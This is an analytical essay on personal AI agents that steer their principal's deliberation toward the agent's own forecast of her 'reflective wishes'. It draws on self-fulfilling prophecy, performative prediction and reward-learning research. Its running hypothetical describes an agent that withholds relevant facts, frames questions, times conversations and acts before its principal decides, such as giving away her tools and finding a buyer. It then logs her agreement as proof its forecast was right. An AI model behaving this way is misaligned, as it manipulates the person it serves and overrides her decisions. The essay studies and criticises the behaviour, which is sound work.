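# AI agents steering their principals' reflection until it matches the agent's predictions

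## What it means to act on a person's predicted reflective wishes

A personal AI agent is a program that carries out tasks for one person, called its principal, over months or years. It often has access to the principal's messages, calendar and accounts, and often acts without asking before each step. To be useful, the agent has to work out what the principal wants, which can be understood in more than one way. It can follow instructions, serve the wishes the principal has at the moment, or try to predict what the principal would want after careful, well-informed thought and act on that prediction.

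People often ask for things they later regret, which is the main reason to act instead on a prediction of what they would want after reflection. The weakness of this policy is that an agent that talks with its principal every day can influence that reflection. The principal may then arrive at the predicted wish because of the agent.

Companies already sell simple agents of this kind and plan more ambitious ones. Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay by the company's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promises everyone an agent that "understands you, your goals, and everything you care about" and works around the clock on its user's relationships, health, career and finances. Meta's *Personal Superintelligence*, a 2025 letter, anticipated a system that would help its users "grow to become the person you aspire to be". Osmonbekov (2026), in *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI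 assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT*, compares the plan with the agents of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which so far lean toward office work such as drafting emails and making presentations. An agent can draft emails with a rough idea of what its user wants, but to help someone with a career, or with becoming a certain kind of person, it needs some idea of who that person would like to be.

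### What people ask for, what they want, and what they would want

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel sorted the possible targets for an AI agent to follow. An agent that follows instructions literally can produce a result like that of King Midas, who turned everything he touched to gold. Following the intention behind the instructions works better, but people form intentions on bad information and sometimes intend harm. Preferences inferred from behavior are also flawed, because addiction and impatience shape what people do, and someone who has had little in life may have learned to want little, a point Gabriel takes from the economist Amartya Sen. An agent could instead follow *informed* preferences, doing what its principal would want if rational and informed. After these come the principal's interests, meaning what is objectively best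 for them, and then values, since a thing can be in someone's interest without being what they ought to do.

What people ask for can differ measurably even from what they currently want. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (2026) compared two ways of telling an AI agent how to choose between lotteries on a person's behalf: the person's own past choices, and a written prompt in which the person described their preferences. About half the subjects conveyed their preferences better through their choices, a quarter did better with the prompt, and for the remaining quarter it made no difference. The gambles were small and well defined, and neither method was meant to find out what the subjects would have chosen after long thought.

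The reason for going beyond a person's present wish is easiest to see when that wish rests on a mistake. Peter Railton, an American philosopher, described such a case in his essay *Moral Realism* (1986). Lonnie, traveling in a foreign country, feels miserable and craves a tall glass of milk. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, and that milk would make him worse while plenty of clear fluids would soon make him better. A helper who knew this would serve him poorly by simply bringing the milk.

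Ignorance can also keep a person from wanting something. *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good* describes Dave, a lonely man who has never thought of getting a cat but would want one if he knew what good company cats can be. In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives an example of poor self-knowledge. Betty feels passionately about a cause, but would reject the feeling if she saw that it came from a desire to impress her friend Beatrice.

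Some of these people's mistakes are easier to check than others. Lonnie can drink some water and see how he feels, and Dave can look after a neighbor's cat for a week. Betty has little to rely on except someone's account of her motives, and if she comes to accept that account, her acceptance may be most of the evidence for it.

Developers have already adopted this standard to a limited extent. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how the company wants its Claude models to behave, treats a user's reliance on the model as acceptable when the user "would endorse" it on reflection. It also warns against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants.

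### The idealized self

Philosophers had worked on the underlying idea for decades before anyone thought of building it into software. According to a *full-information account*, a person's good is what they would want if they knew all the relevant facts and reasoned without error. Railton imagines giving an actual person, A, complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited imagination, and faultless reasoning about means and ends. On his account, A's good is what this idealized version of him, A+, would want A to want if A+ were to find himself back in A's position.

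The last step matters because A+ has different needs from A. For instance, A+ already has all the information, while A may badly need more. Lonnie-Plus knows that Lonnie is dehydrated and how unappealing he will find clear liquids. Railton held that water is good for Lonnie because of the state of his body and his circumstances, not because Lonnie-Plus would recommend it. Lonnie-Plus would recommend it for those same reasons.

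No agent can consult a being with complete knowledge, so a more modest notion has to do. The *idealized self* is the principal as they would be after reflecting well, with better information and fewer errors. What an agent expects this idealized self to want are the principal's *predicted reflective wishes*. The word "predicted" is needed because the idealized self is never there to answer questions. As Gabriel notes, aiming at informed preferences means passing the preferences we actually observe through a corrective filter, and the method then stops being purely empirical. (Some philosophers doubt that there is any one idealized self to predict.)

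In a footnote, Railton also noted a difficulty that bears directly on personal agents. Giving someone full information to find out what he would want with it "may perturb his psychology" and alter the very preferences being studied. Merely reflecting on one's preferences tends to change them. Railton thought this called for caution and a theory of such disturbances, but he did not take it as a reason to abandon the idea of a person's real interests.

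Later research supports Railton's point that an observer can disturb a person's wishes by measuring them. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews work from psychology and economics on how questions shape people's answers. People view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate, and they express different preferences depending on whether a researcher asks them to choose, to rate or to name a price. An agent that already holds a forecast of a person's wishes may shift them toward that forecast.

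*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) brought the idea to AI research, asking what goal to give a machine far more intelligent than its makers. In its starting example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his request without helping him. Yudkowsky used *volition* for the sense in which Fred wants box B, and proposed that the machine act on the coherent extrapolated volition of humanity as a whole, meaning roughly what we would wish "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were", and had grown up farther together, to the extent that our wishes then agreed. The machine would work out these wishes using a model of people's minds, and the proposal did not call for it to persuade anyone.

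Yudkowsky graded extrapolations of a person's wishes by their distance from the person's present self. At short distance, the person would readily agree once someone explained. At medium distance, they would agree only after extended education and argument, but the conclusion would then look obvious. At long distance, their present self could not understand the conclusion at all. He advised people helping others in everyday life to stay within short distance, because people are bad at extrapolating one another's wishes and too fond of meddling in one another's lives. If the person still disagrees after hearing the argument, the helper should accept their answer. He thought a superhuman machine would call for different precautions.

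Fred's box and Lonnie's water are cases of short distance, because each man would agree after learning one fact, which anyone could tell him. Most of the large decisions in a life are at a greater distance. The principal would come to agree only after long discussion, and that discussion may well be with a personal agent.

### Mara's workshop

In a hypothetical case, Mara has inherited her late father's workshop and can either keep it or sell it and take a job abroad. A number from 0 to 1 represents the strength of her wish to sell and go, where 0 means she is set on keeping the workshop, 0.5 means she is evenly torn, and 1 means she is set on leaving. Her agent uses years of her messages to predict that, on careful reflection, her wish would be at 0.8. This number is the predicted strength of her wish, not the agent's confidence in its prediction.

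Suppose also that if Mara had thought it over without the agent, talking to friends and spending some weekends at the workbench, she would have ended at 0.3. Nobody in the story can observe this. The answer she would have reached is not necessarily right, because without the agent she might have overlooked something important, and a fully informed Mara might side with either number.

The agent now offers to help Mara think. It writes a list of questions, with the cost of the leaking roof near the top. It arranges a call with a former colleague who loves living abroad, but never mentions the neighbor who would gladly rent half the workshop. It treats her hesitation as grief that will ease with time, but takes her growing interest in the job as her considered judgment and builds on it. Everything it tells her is true. After six weeks she stands at 0.8. She sells and moves, and a year later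 she tells the agent that she is glad and that it knew her better than she knew herself. The agent logs the prediction as correct and relies on its forecasts a little more the next time.

The agent steered its principal during those six weeks. *Steering* is influence by an agent that moves the principal's conclusions toward the agent's prediction, whether or not the agent intends it. Steering accounts for the whole difference between 0.3 and 0.8.

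The agent predicts what its principal would want on reflection, guides that reflection, obtains the principal's agreement, and then counts the agreement as proof that it predicted well. The problem is the combination of guiding the reflection and treating the result as a test of the prediction. If the agent had made its forecast and stayed out of Mara's deliberation, she would have arrived at 0.3 and the agent would have learned that its forecast was wrong. If it had guided her but drawn no conclusion from her agreement, it might still have wronged her, but it would not have misled itself. Mara's approval may also be weak evidence that the agent served her, for reasons that need a separate argument.

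None of this requires a bad motive. Mara's agent may be well-meaning, in the sense that its makers trained it to pursue her good and it does so. It may also believe its prediction, in the sense that it would give the same forecast to anyone who asked. If anything, confidence makes matters worse, because an agent sure of its 0.8 forecast will treat Mara's reluctance as an error and correcting it as help.

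The closest published precedent is a story in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024). Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. Its developers trained the assistant to maximize her future satisfaction, and it learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly without guilt and endorses what the assistant did, though she might have found this outcome horrifying when she made the request.

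Mara's agent has a better aim than Alice's assistant, because it is trying to do what Mara would want on reflection and not merely to leave her satisfied. Its failure is also harder to see. Anyone can compare the outcome in Alice's case with the instruction she gave, but Mara was undecided, so there is no earlier decision to compare the outcome with.

### Flattery, manipulation and honest advice

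Steering moves a principal away from where she would otherwise have ended up, so it differs from sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with what a person already thinks. AI developers worry a good deal about sycophancy, and Anthropic's document tells Claude to avoid it. A sycophantic agent would have told Mara in the first week that of course she must keep her father's workshop. Mara's agent was willing to disagree with her, so it could pass a sycophancy check that looked for an agent giving way to its user's opinions.

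The agent also did not manipulate Mara for someone else's gain, since nobody earns anything from her decision. Such manipulation is a reasonable worry about companies that sell attention, and Osmonbekov raises it about Meta, whose core business is advertising. If the agent had earned a commission on the sale of the workshop, the familiar remedies (disclosure, a ban on commissions, a different supplier) would have helped somewhat. But the four steps can occur even when no one has a commercial interest in the decision.

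Manipulation in a wider sense is harder to rule out. Anthropic defines it as influence that bypasses a person's rational agency, without mentioning who profits. It also counts selective emphasis as deception when it creates a false impression. The agent's silence about the neighbor seems to fail that standard, though its order of questions might pass.

An honest adviser is the hardest of the three to distinguish from the agent, because advisers also change people's minds, often for the better. Suppose Mara's brother thinks she should go and tells her why. She knows whose opinion she is hearing and can discount it accordingly. If she answers that she would miss working with her hands, he has to treat that as a reason, and it may change his mind. He also leaves her able to reconsider. *A New Theory of Value for Post-AGI Economics* (2026) describes the opposite danger, that an AI delegate may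 pursue a person's stated objective while gradually narrowing that person's capacity to revise it.

If Mara comes to agree with her brother, he has won an argument, but he does not conclude that he had correctly measured what she wanted all along. The agent may have used the same sentences in the same friendly tone, so a transcript of any one conversation might not show which of them was talking to her.

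## How a prediction of someone's wishes can make itself true

Mara's agent predicted a wish, helped bring it about, and then treated it as confirmation of the prediction. A *self-fulfilling prediction* is one that comes true partly because someone made it or acted on it. Sociologists and economists began studying such predictions in banks, markets and elections long before personal agents existed, and many of their findings apply to Mara's case.

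### The bank that failed because people expected it to

The term "self-fulfilling prophecy" comes from American sociology. Merton (1948), in *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, imagined a sound bank in 1932 whose depositors hear a rumor that it is insolvent. They line up to withdraw their money, the line alarms other depositors, and within two days the bank has failed. The rumor was false when it started, but the withdrawals made it true. A prediction about people becomes part of the situation they respond to, whereas predicting the return of Halley's comet does not affect its orbit. Merton added that the person who made the prediction "will cite the actual course of events as proof that he was right".

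Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, sets out the steps by which a belief makes itself true. A teacher believes that a student is gifted, so he teaches her better, and she does well because of the better teaching. In the ordinary case, she was already gifted and his belief was simply accurate. She gets good marks in both cases, so telling them apart requires asking how she would have done if the teacher had believed something else. His belief produced the result if she would have done poorly under a teacher who thought her mediocre, but not if she would have excelled anyway. Psychologists who have reviewed the classroom research conclude that teachers' expectations come true mainly because they were accurate to begin with, so a confirmed expectation doesn't prove that the teacher influenced the result.

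Biggs also requires that at least some of the people involved misunderstand what happened and think the belief merely reflected reality. British drivers keep left because they expect other drivers to keep left, but they know this is the reason, so Biggs doesn't count the custom as a self-fulfilling prophecy. Mara's agent meets this stricter standard, but her brother doesn't, because he knows he persuaded her.

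### How the forecast reaches Mara

A forecast of Mara's wishes can change them only if it reaches her somehow, and an agent that handles her messages and calendar has several ways of getting it to her.

The most direct way for the agent to influence Mara is to tell her its prediction: "From everything you've written, I think you'd be happier abroad." Because the agent has read years of her messages, she may take this as a fact about herself, like a blood test result. But a stated prediction is also the easiest kind of influence to resist, since she can ask what it is based on or refuse to go along with it. Merton used the term "suicidal prophecy" for a prediction that changes people's behavior in a way that makes it false.

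Even if the agent keeps its forecast to itself, the forecast can still affect which facts and arguments it presents first. If it expects Mara to sell the workshop, the leaking roof will seem more relevant to it than the neighbor who wants to rent, because the roof bears on the decision it expects. The facts she hears first also affect how she interprets the rest. Once she thinks of the workshop as an expense, a tax bill fits that view and a good afternoon at the workbench seems like a distraction from it.

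Questions can also steer her reflection without asserting anything. "What would you do with the money?" gets her to picture selling the workshop in detail, while "What would you miss?" gets her to picture keeping it. Questions also limit the options she considers. As long as the agent asks whether she wants to keep the workshop or sell it, she is unlikely to think of keeping half and renting out the rest.

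Even if every conversation is balanced, the agent can influence the result by choosing when to stop. Suppose Mara's mood varies, and she leans toward leaving in one weekly conversation out of four. If she and the agent agree in advance to settle the matter in the sixth week, there is a 25% chance that she will be leaning toward leaving then. Suppose instead that the agent says "It sounds as though you've decided" the first time she leans toward leaving, and otherwise suggests giving it another week. If her mood each week is independent of her mood in other weeks, the chance that she decides to leave within six weeks rises to about 82%.

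Finally, the agent can act before Mara has finished thinking. It gives away the duplicate tools, finds a buyer for the lathe and arranges a three-month trial at the job abroad. By the time she sits down to decide, the workshop is half empty and she has friends in the new city. The agent has changed her circumstances as well as her thoughts, so she may be right that, given the life she now has, she would rather go. *Simulating Life Paths with Digital Twins* (Poonsiriwong, Yin and colleagues, 2025) reviews research finding that people also tend to underestimate how well they will adapt to setbacks. Mara might well have settled into either life, in which case an agent that acted early could have made either forecast come true.

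### Fixed points

In 1928 the economist Oskar Morgenstern argued that economic forecasting could not work, because people who hear a forecast act on it and so change the outcome. *The Predictability of Social Events* (Grunberg and Modigliani, 1954) disputed this for prices. Herbert Simon did the same that year for elections, where voters may switch to the predicted winner or to the underdog. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) summarizes the argument. A forecaster keeps a private forecast to himself, while people hear and react to a public one. Let R(p) be the outcome when the forecaster publishes p, where p and R(p) are both between 0 and 1. The public forecast is correct if R(p) = p.

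A *fixed point* is a value that a process returns unchanged, as R does here. R must have one if a small change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. On a square with forecasts along the bottom and outcomes up the side, R is then an unbroken line from the left edge to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where the forecast equals the outcome.

To find that point, the forecaster needs to know how people will react, including how much they will believe him, as Palacio-Vera (2023) points out in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*. In a fuller model of an economy, there may be no correct public forecast. Jordan (1980) proved this in *On the predictability of economic events* for forecasts based on any data outside a very narrow class.

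A forecast at a fixed point is correct once people have heard it, but that doesn't show it was correct beforehand. Merton's bank has two fixed points, survival and failure. Either forecast comes true if everyone believes it, but the bank would have survived if nobody had made a forecast. Palacio-Vera found that when people do what they expect others to do, as in a bank run, a public forecast that everyone believes can be correct even where no correct private forecast was possible.

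*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) brought the subject into machine learning. It calls a prediction *performative* if it influences the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a borrower to default charges her a higher interest rate, which makes it harder for her to repay. When the data seem to drift, developers usually retrain their model on newer data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that if people react weakly enough to the model, and some technical conditions hold, repeated retraining settles on a *performatively stable* model, which stays the same when retrained on the data it helped to create. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because the data collected while such a model is in use give no reason to doubt it.

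Perdomo and colleagues give the example of a coin whose bias depends on the forecast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the coin would land heads 70% of the time if nobody predicted anything, and that each percentage point by which the forecast exceeds 50% raises the chance of heads by 0.2 points. A model that retrains on the results settles on a forecast of 75%, and the coin then lands heads 75% of the time. The forecast is perfectly calibrated, but it is five points higher than the chance of heads without a prediction.

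The stable model doesn't even have the smallest error. A model that announced 83% would push the share of heads to about 77%, and its average squared error would be lower, because a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. There are therefore two ways to predict well, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call learning and steering. A predictor can find out what people are like, or it can move them to where they are easier to predict. (Training can reward the second without anyone intending it, as Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, note of recommender systems.)

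### Mara's case in numbers

A simple formula shows how the loop works for Mara. Let b be her *unsteered conclusion*, meaning what she would have concluded had the agent not influenced her reflection. Let p be the agent's prediction, and let k be the strength of its influence, from 0 for none to 1 for complete. She ends at

x = (1 − k)b + kp.

With b = 0.3, p = 0.8 and k = 0.5, she ends at 0.55. The agent sees an error of 0.25, but its prediction was off by 0.5 from the conclusion she would have reached without steering. The error it sees is always 1 − k times the true error, so an agent with more influence looks more accurate. At k = 0.9, the same prediction would appear to be off by only 0.05.

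What happens next depends on whether the influence lasts and whether the agent revises its forecast. Suppose Mara and the agent return to the question every week. An agent that updates honestly uses Mara's last conclusion as its next forecast. Each table entry gives the forecast before a conversation and Mara's position after it, with k fixed at 0.5.

| Conversation | Influence fades, agent updates | Influence lasts, agent keeps its forecast | Influence lasts, agent updates |
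|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 → 0.55 | 0.80 → 0.55 | 0.80 → 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.55 → 0.425 | 0.80 → 0.675 | 0.55 → 0.55 |
| 3 | 0.425 → 0.363 | 0.80 → 0.738 | 0.55 → 0.55 |
| 6 | 0.316 → 0.308 | 0.80 → 0.792 | 0.55 → 0.55 |

If the influence fades, Mara returns to 0.3 before each conversation, and honest updating corrects the mistake. The forecast keeps falling until it reaches 0.3, which is the only fixed point as long as k is below 1. This can take many conversations if the agent is very influential. At k = 0.9, the forecast would still be 0.47 after ten.

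If the influence lasts and the agent sticks to its forecast, each conversation starts where the previous one ended. Mara moves to 0.55, then 0.675, and on toward 0.8. After six weeks she is at 0.79, close to how her story went. No single conversation has to be very persuasive, as long as the agent keeps pulling in the same direction.

The most troubling result comes when the influence lasts and the agent does update. Mara ends the first conversation at 0.55 and the agent adopts 0.55 as its new forecast. After that nothing pulls her either way, so both stay there and every later prediction is exactly right. The agent revised its forecast on the evidence, as an honest forecaster should, yet it is still 0.25 away from the conclusion she would have reached unsteered. Every number from 0 to 1 is now a fixed point. If the agent had started from a forecast of 0.1, both would have settled at 0.2,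 and its record would have been just as perfect from the second week on. This clearly meets Biggs's test, since a different forecast by the agent would have led Mara to a different conclusion. But you can't tell this from the agent's log, because its run of correct forecasts would look the same if Mara had been at 0.55 all along.

Brown, Hod and Kalemaj (2020) study lasting influence in *Performative Prediction in a Stateful World*, where a population's reaction to a model depends on the state that earlier models left it in. In one of their examples, the population moves a fixed fraction of the way toward its response to the latest model. This is the formula above with Mara's current position in place of b.

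Real influence probably fades only partly between conversations. If a tenth of Mara's shift wears off each time, an agent that updates will eventually return to 0.3, but getting halfway takes about fourteen conversations, and she may have sold the workshop by then. Acting early makes this worse, because tools that the agent has given away don't come back between conversations.

The formula is only an illustration, since people don't average their views with a forecast. The value of k will vary by subject and from week to week, and it can be negative. If Mara resents the agent for telling her what she wants, k might be −0.2, and she would end at 0.2, further from the forecast than she would have ended on her own. A negative k is more likely when the agent announces its forecast than when it only arranges the questions, because people seldom react against influence they haven't noticed.

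### Leaving a dollar on the table

*AI prediction leads people to forgo guaranteed rewards* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) reports evidence that people change their behavior because they believe an AI has predicted it. Its four online studies, with 1,305 participants in total, used Newcomb's paradox, a philosophical puzzle about prediction and choice. In the basic task, Box A always held one dollar, and Box B held either three dollars or nothing. Participants could take both boxes or only Box B. The researchers told them that an AI had already predicted their choice. Box B held three dollars if the AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and was empty otherwise.

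Since the contents can no longer change, taking both boxes always pays a dollar more. But someone who thinks the AI has correctly predicted their choice may leave the dollar, expecting Box B to be full, even though the AI made no real predictions.

In the first study, 41% of participants who heard about an AI left the dollar, compared with 26% of those who heard that a spinning wheel had determined Box B's contents. In the second study, 42% to 45% left it with an AI and 15% with a random device. Pooling the two studies, Naito and Shirado found that the AI raised the odds of leaving the dollar by a factor of 3.39 (95% confidence interval 2.45 to 4.70). Leaving the dollar reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, depending on what the AI had supposedly predicted. A participant who leaves it loses a quarter of the available money when Box B is full and all of it when Box B is empty.

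Naito and Shirado conclude that over 40% of participants treated the AI as a predictive authority. Some people leave the dollar even when a wheel determines what is in the box, so the AI itself accounts for only 15 to 30 percentage points. Participants had no information about the AI's accuracy, and in the second study they guessed on average that it would be right about 62% of the time. That is less than the two-thirds needed for leaving the dollar to pay, even for someone who believes their choice and the prediction are correlated.

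The effect persisted after failed predictions. In the fourth study, participants played five rounds and saw the result of each. For about half of them, the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, so Box B was always empty. The AI's apparent accuracy rose from 48.5% to 69.3%, not because it learned anything but because participants adapted by taking both boxes. This is a simple self-fulfilling prediction, since people who keep finding a box empty have good reason to take the dollar. More surprisingly, 30.6% still left the dollar in the last round, twice the share who did so with a random device in the second study.

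Predictions made by humans can have this effect too. Naito and Shirado described hypothetical situations, such as a company predicting whether a job candidate would interview elsewhere. In these situations, 27% of choices followed the pattern of leaving the dollar when an AI made the prediction, compared with 37% when a human expert did and 11% when there was no predictor.

The experiment shows that participants changed their choices, but not that their values changed. They presumably liked money as much afterwards as before, and went about getting it differently because of what they believed about the predictor. When they first chose, they didn't know what the AI had predicted, so they weren't adjusting their choices to match it. But the experiment does suggest that someone like Mara may credit an AI with knowing what she will do before it has given her any reason to.

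### When people see the forecast

*You Know What You Will Like* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) cites work from 2003 and 2013 showing that when people see a predicted rating, their own rating moves toward it. It also cites a field experiment on MovieLens, a movie recommendation site, in which recommendations changed what members expected to think of movies they hadn't seen, which in turn changed what they watched. But the same person will rate the same movie differently on different occasions, so seeing a predicted rating might change the rating someone gives without changing how much they enjoyed the movie.

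In the new part of their study, Chen and colleagues compared how well people and recommender systems predict people's movie ratings. MovieLens invited members to guess how they would rate movies they hadn't seen, and 277 members later rated 551 of them. The members' guesses correlated at 0.69 with their later ratings, compared with 0.34 for the site's predictions and 0.54 to 0.59 for stronger recommenders that the researchers trained.

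A person's own guess can be self-fulfilling too, since someone who has said "four stars" may feel bound to give four. Chen and colleagues therefore also looked at movies that members had rated years earlier and then reported as unseen. The new guesses couldn't have influenced the old ratings, yet the two still had a correlation of 0.67. The recommenders did at least as well as the members on these movies, which many people had rated. Selling a father's workshop is very different from choosing a movie, but an agent doesn't have thousands of other people's ratings for Mara's decision. It should be slow to assume that its 0.8 is a better guide than her own sense of what she would like.

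Poonsiriwong and colleagues studied decisions more like hers. They asked 192 Americans aged 18 to 28 to name a real choice they were facing between two options, such as whether to take a job in another city. Some participants then spent seven to ten minutes talking with an animated avatar of themselves, thirty years older and with their own cloned voice. The avatar described a good life after taking one of the options. Among those who spoke only with the avatar for their first option, 18.4% switched to that option, compared with 8.1% of a control group who thought the decision over in their usual way. For the second option, the figures were 15.4% and 5.3%. With fewer than 40 people in each group, neither difference was statistically significant.

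Meeting avatars for both options had a clearer effect. In that group, 34.2% changed their minds, compared with 10.8% of the control group. People switched in both directions, so a change of mind after talking with an AI is not in itself a sign of steering.

In another group, the software also proposed a third option based on the goals and values the participant had described. This was the study's closest equivalent to a predicted preference, though the researchers describe the avatars as simulations, not predictions. 20% of the group chose the proposed option, while 2.7% of the control group chose something other than their original two options. Because the control group heard no such proposal, the comparison doesn't show whether the software found something these people would have wanted anyway or talked them into it. The researchers recorded the choices straight after the conversations,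 so the results also don't show whether the shifts lasted. In Mara's case, whether the shift lasts determines whether an agent that updates honestly ever discovers its mistake.

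## Learning objectives that reward changing the principal

The formula for Mara's case took the strength of the agent's influence, k, as given, but training can also determine it. Developers often train agents by *reinforcement learning*, in which an agent tries many ways of acting and the training strengthens those that score well. A *policy* specifies what the agent does in every situation it might meet. If the score depends on what a person thinks, and the agent can influence that, the highest-scoring policy may be to change the person's thinking. This can happen even if nobody intended the agent to be manipulative.

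### Bob and the conspiracy theories

Most methods for training AI systems on human preferences use a single fixed *reward function*, a rule that gives each outcome a score. Carroll and colleagues, who told the story of Alice and her diet, instead model a person as having one reward function for each possible state of mind, which includes beliefs, emotions and preferences. The AI's actions can change the person's state of mind, and therefore which reward function applies.

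In their main example, an AI system decides at each step whether to show Bob conspiracy theories. In his natural state, Bob scores being left alone at +10 and being shown a conspiracy theory at −100. Seeing one turns him into a conspiracy theorist, who scores seeing more at +100 and being left alone at −100. If the system stops showing them, he returns to his natural state.

Bob's view of what the system should do differs between his two states of mind, so its designers have to decide which state's scores count. Let a₀, a₁, … be the system's actions over n steps, θ₀, θ₁, … Bob's state of mind at each action, and θₙ his state of mind at the end. R(a; θ) is the score Bob gives action a when he is in state θ.

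*Real-time reward* scores each action by the state of mind Bob is in when it occurs:

R(a₀; θ₀) + R(a₁; θ₁) + … + R(aₙ₋₁; θₙ₋₁).

*Final reward* scores all the actions by the state of mind he ends up in:

R(a₀; θₙ) + R(a₁; θₙ) + … + R(aₙ₋₁; θₙ).

Real-time reward has some appeal because it uses the judgment of the person living through each moment, and final reward does too because it uses the person's judgment when they have the most experience. The table compares the total score for always leaving Bob alone with the total for pushing conspiracy theories at every step.

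| Steps | Real-time: leave alone | Real-time: push | Final: leave alone | Final: push |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 | 10 | 100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 | 20 | 200 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 | 30 | 300 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 | 100 | 1,000 |

Under real-time reward, the first push scores −100 because Bob still hates it. Each later push scores +100, so pushing is the better choice once there are at least three steps. Under final reward, pushing is the better choice from the first step, because Bob gives his score only after he has become a conspiracy theorist and approves of the pushing that made him one.

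Carroll and colleagues argue that common training methods resemble these two objectives. Training recommender systems on clicks resembles real-time reward, because users click on what they want at that moment. The usual method of training chatbots on human ratings resembles final reward, because people rate a response after it has had a chance to persuade or flatter them. Mara's statement a year after the move that she is glad would also be a final-reward score if her agent's developers trained on it.

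### Why a long horizon favors change

Carroll and colleagues prove that the bad result in Bob's example also occurs in a whole class of cases. Their Theorem 1 concerns a finite world in which actions have predictable effects. The person has two possible reward functions and starts with the first. A certain action switches them to the second, and they can't switch back. Real-time reward scores each step by the reward function the person has at the time. If the agent can earn a higher average real-time reward per step after the switch than it ever could without it, and it plans far enough ahead, then every optimal policy makes the switch.

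This is because the loss from changing someone is temporary, while the gain continues for as long as the agent works for them. The theorem doesn't quite cover Bob's case, because he can recover, but the arithmetic is similar. Compared with leaving him alone, the first push loses the agent 110 points and each later push gains it 90, so two later pushes more than make up the loss. A personal agent may work for its principal for decades, so even a very unpleasant change could eventually bring the agent a net gain if it left the principal easier to satisfy.

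Making the agent plan less far ahead does not reliably remove the incentive to influence the principal. It rules out slow forms of influence, but it also makes the agent ignore the long-term costs of influence. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets more clicks at first but later makes users trust the site less. A system that looks only one step ahead will choose clickbait, while one that looks further ahead can learn to avoid it. Under final reward, the table also shows that pushing Bob is worthwhile even over a single step.

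A defender of real-time reward could object that the scores must be wrong. If Bob dreads becoming a conspiracy theorist, he should score the first push far below −100, low enough to outweigh all the later gains. Carroll and colleagues reply that the Bob who has become a conspiracy theorist could then raise his own scores to make the influence worthwhile again, and neither Bob would have a reason to stop adjusting his scores. Adding up the scores also assumes that 100 points mean the same thing to both Bobs, which nobody knows how to check.

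In a second example from Carroll and colleagues, Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and her AI trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she doesn't want to be nudged. Once she has exercised, she is full of energy and wants the trainer to nudge her whenever she is tired. Diana's scores are the same as Bob's, but many people would want the system to leave Bob alone and might want the trainer to nudge Diana. No rule based only on the scores can do both. Mara's agent, which treats her hesitation as grief that will pass, in effect assumes she is like Diana.

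### Optimizing for the right self

One response is to choose a single reward function as the correct one and to judge every action by it, whatever the person thinks at the time. Carroll and colleagues call this *privileged reward*. If σ is the chosen state of mind, the objective is

R(a₀; σ) + R(a₁; σ) + … + R(aₙ₋₁; σ).

They list Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition as an example, and an agent that serves its principal's idealized self has the same kind of objective. Such an agent gains nothing just by making its principal easier to please. If the chosen self is Bob in his natural state, the agent leaves him alone.

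Someone still has to choose which version of the person the AI should serve. If the designers choose Bob the conspiracy theorist, the best policy is to push forever. Even a sensible choice can produce a strange result, as Carroll and colleagues show with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't pursuing it, but his AI assistant could motivate him to. If he became a poet, he would come to dislike it and lose the ambition. An assistant that optimizes for the ambitious Derek will still push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he then gives each step a score of −10.

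Mara's agent may also have a more ordinary reason to change her mind. Suppose its objective is fixed by her idealized self, which favors selling the workshop. The agent gets no points for her agreement, but it can't sell without her signature. Since she is reluctant, persuading her is one way to get a high score.

The idealized self might object to this. On reflection, Mara may care about reaching the decision by herself, and a reward function that scored steering low enough would stop the agent from doing it. This is probably the best defense of privileged reward, but the agent would also have to predict how much she would mind being steered.

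The agent also has no direct access to the chosen reward function. Carroll and colleagues consider two ways of finding a person's "true" reward function, if there is one. The first is to infer it from what the person says and does, correcting for their biases, but earlier work cited by Carroll and colleagues shows that learning people's biases is impossible in general. The second is to put the person in a position to judge without error, which nobody can reach. So in practice the agent has to keep learning from the actual Mara, whom it is also influencing.

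Kanwal and Tran take up the same model and propose regulating how an AI system influences people's preferences over time, instead of choosing one set of preferences for it to satisfy. Their conditions include that people endorse the changes on reflection and that limits on the system's influence protect against manipulation. An agent that guides its principal's reflection may be able to produce that endorsement itself, so protection against this kind of steering would depend mostly on the limits.

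### Choosing which parent to ask

*Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) studies agents that are still learning what they should want while they act. Its running example is a child deciding whether to become a banker or a doctor. The child will ask one parent and adopt whichever goal that parent names. Being a banker is easier, so the child will score 10 if the parent says banker and only 1 if the parent says doctor.

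Whether asking counts as learning depends on what the parents would say. If they always agree, the child learns a fact about the world by asking either of them. Armstrong and colleagues call this kind of learning *uninfluenceable*, because the facts alone determine the goal. But if the child knows that the mother would say "banker" and the father would say "doctor", the child can choose a goal by choosing whom to ask, and a child who wants a high score will ask the mother. This is *riggable learning*, in which the learner's actions change, on average, what it learns.

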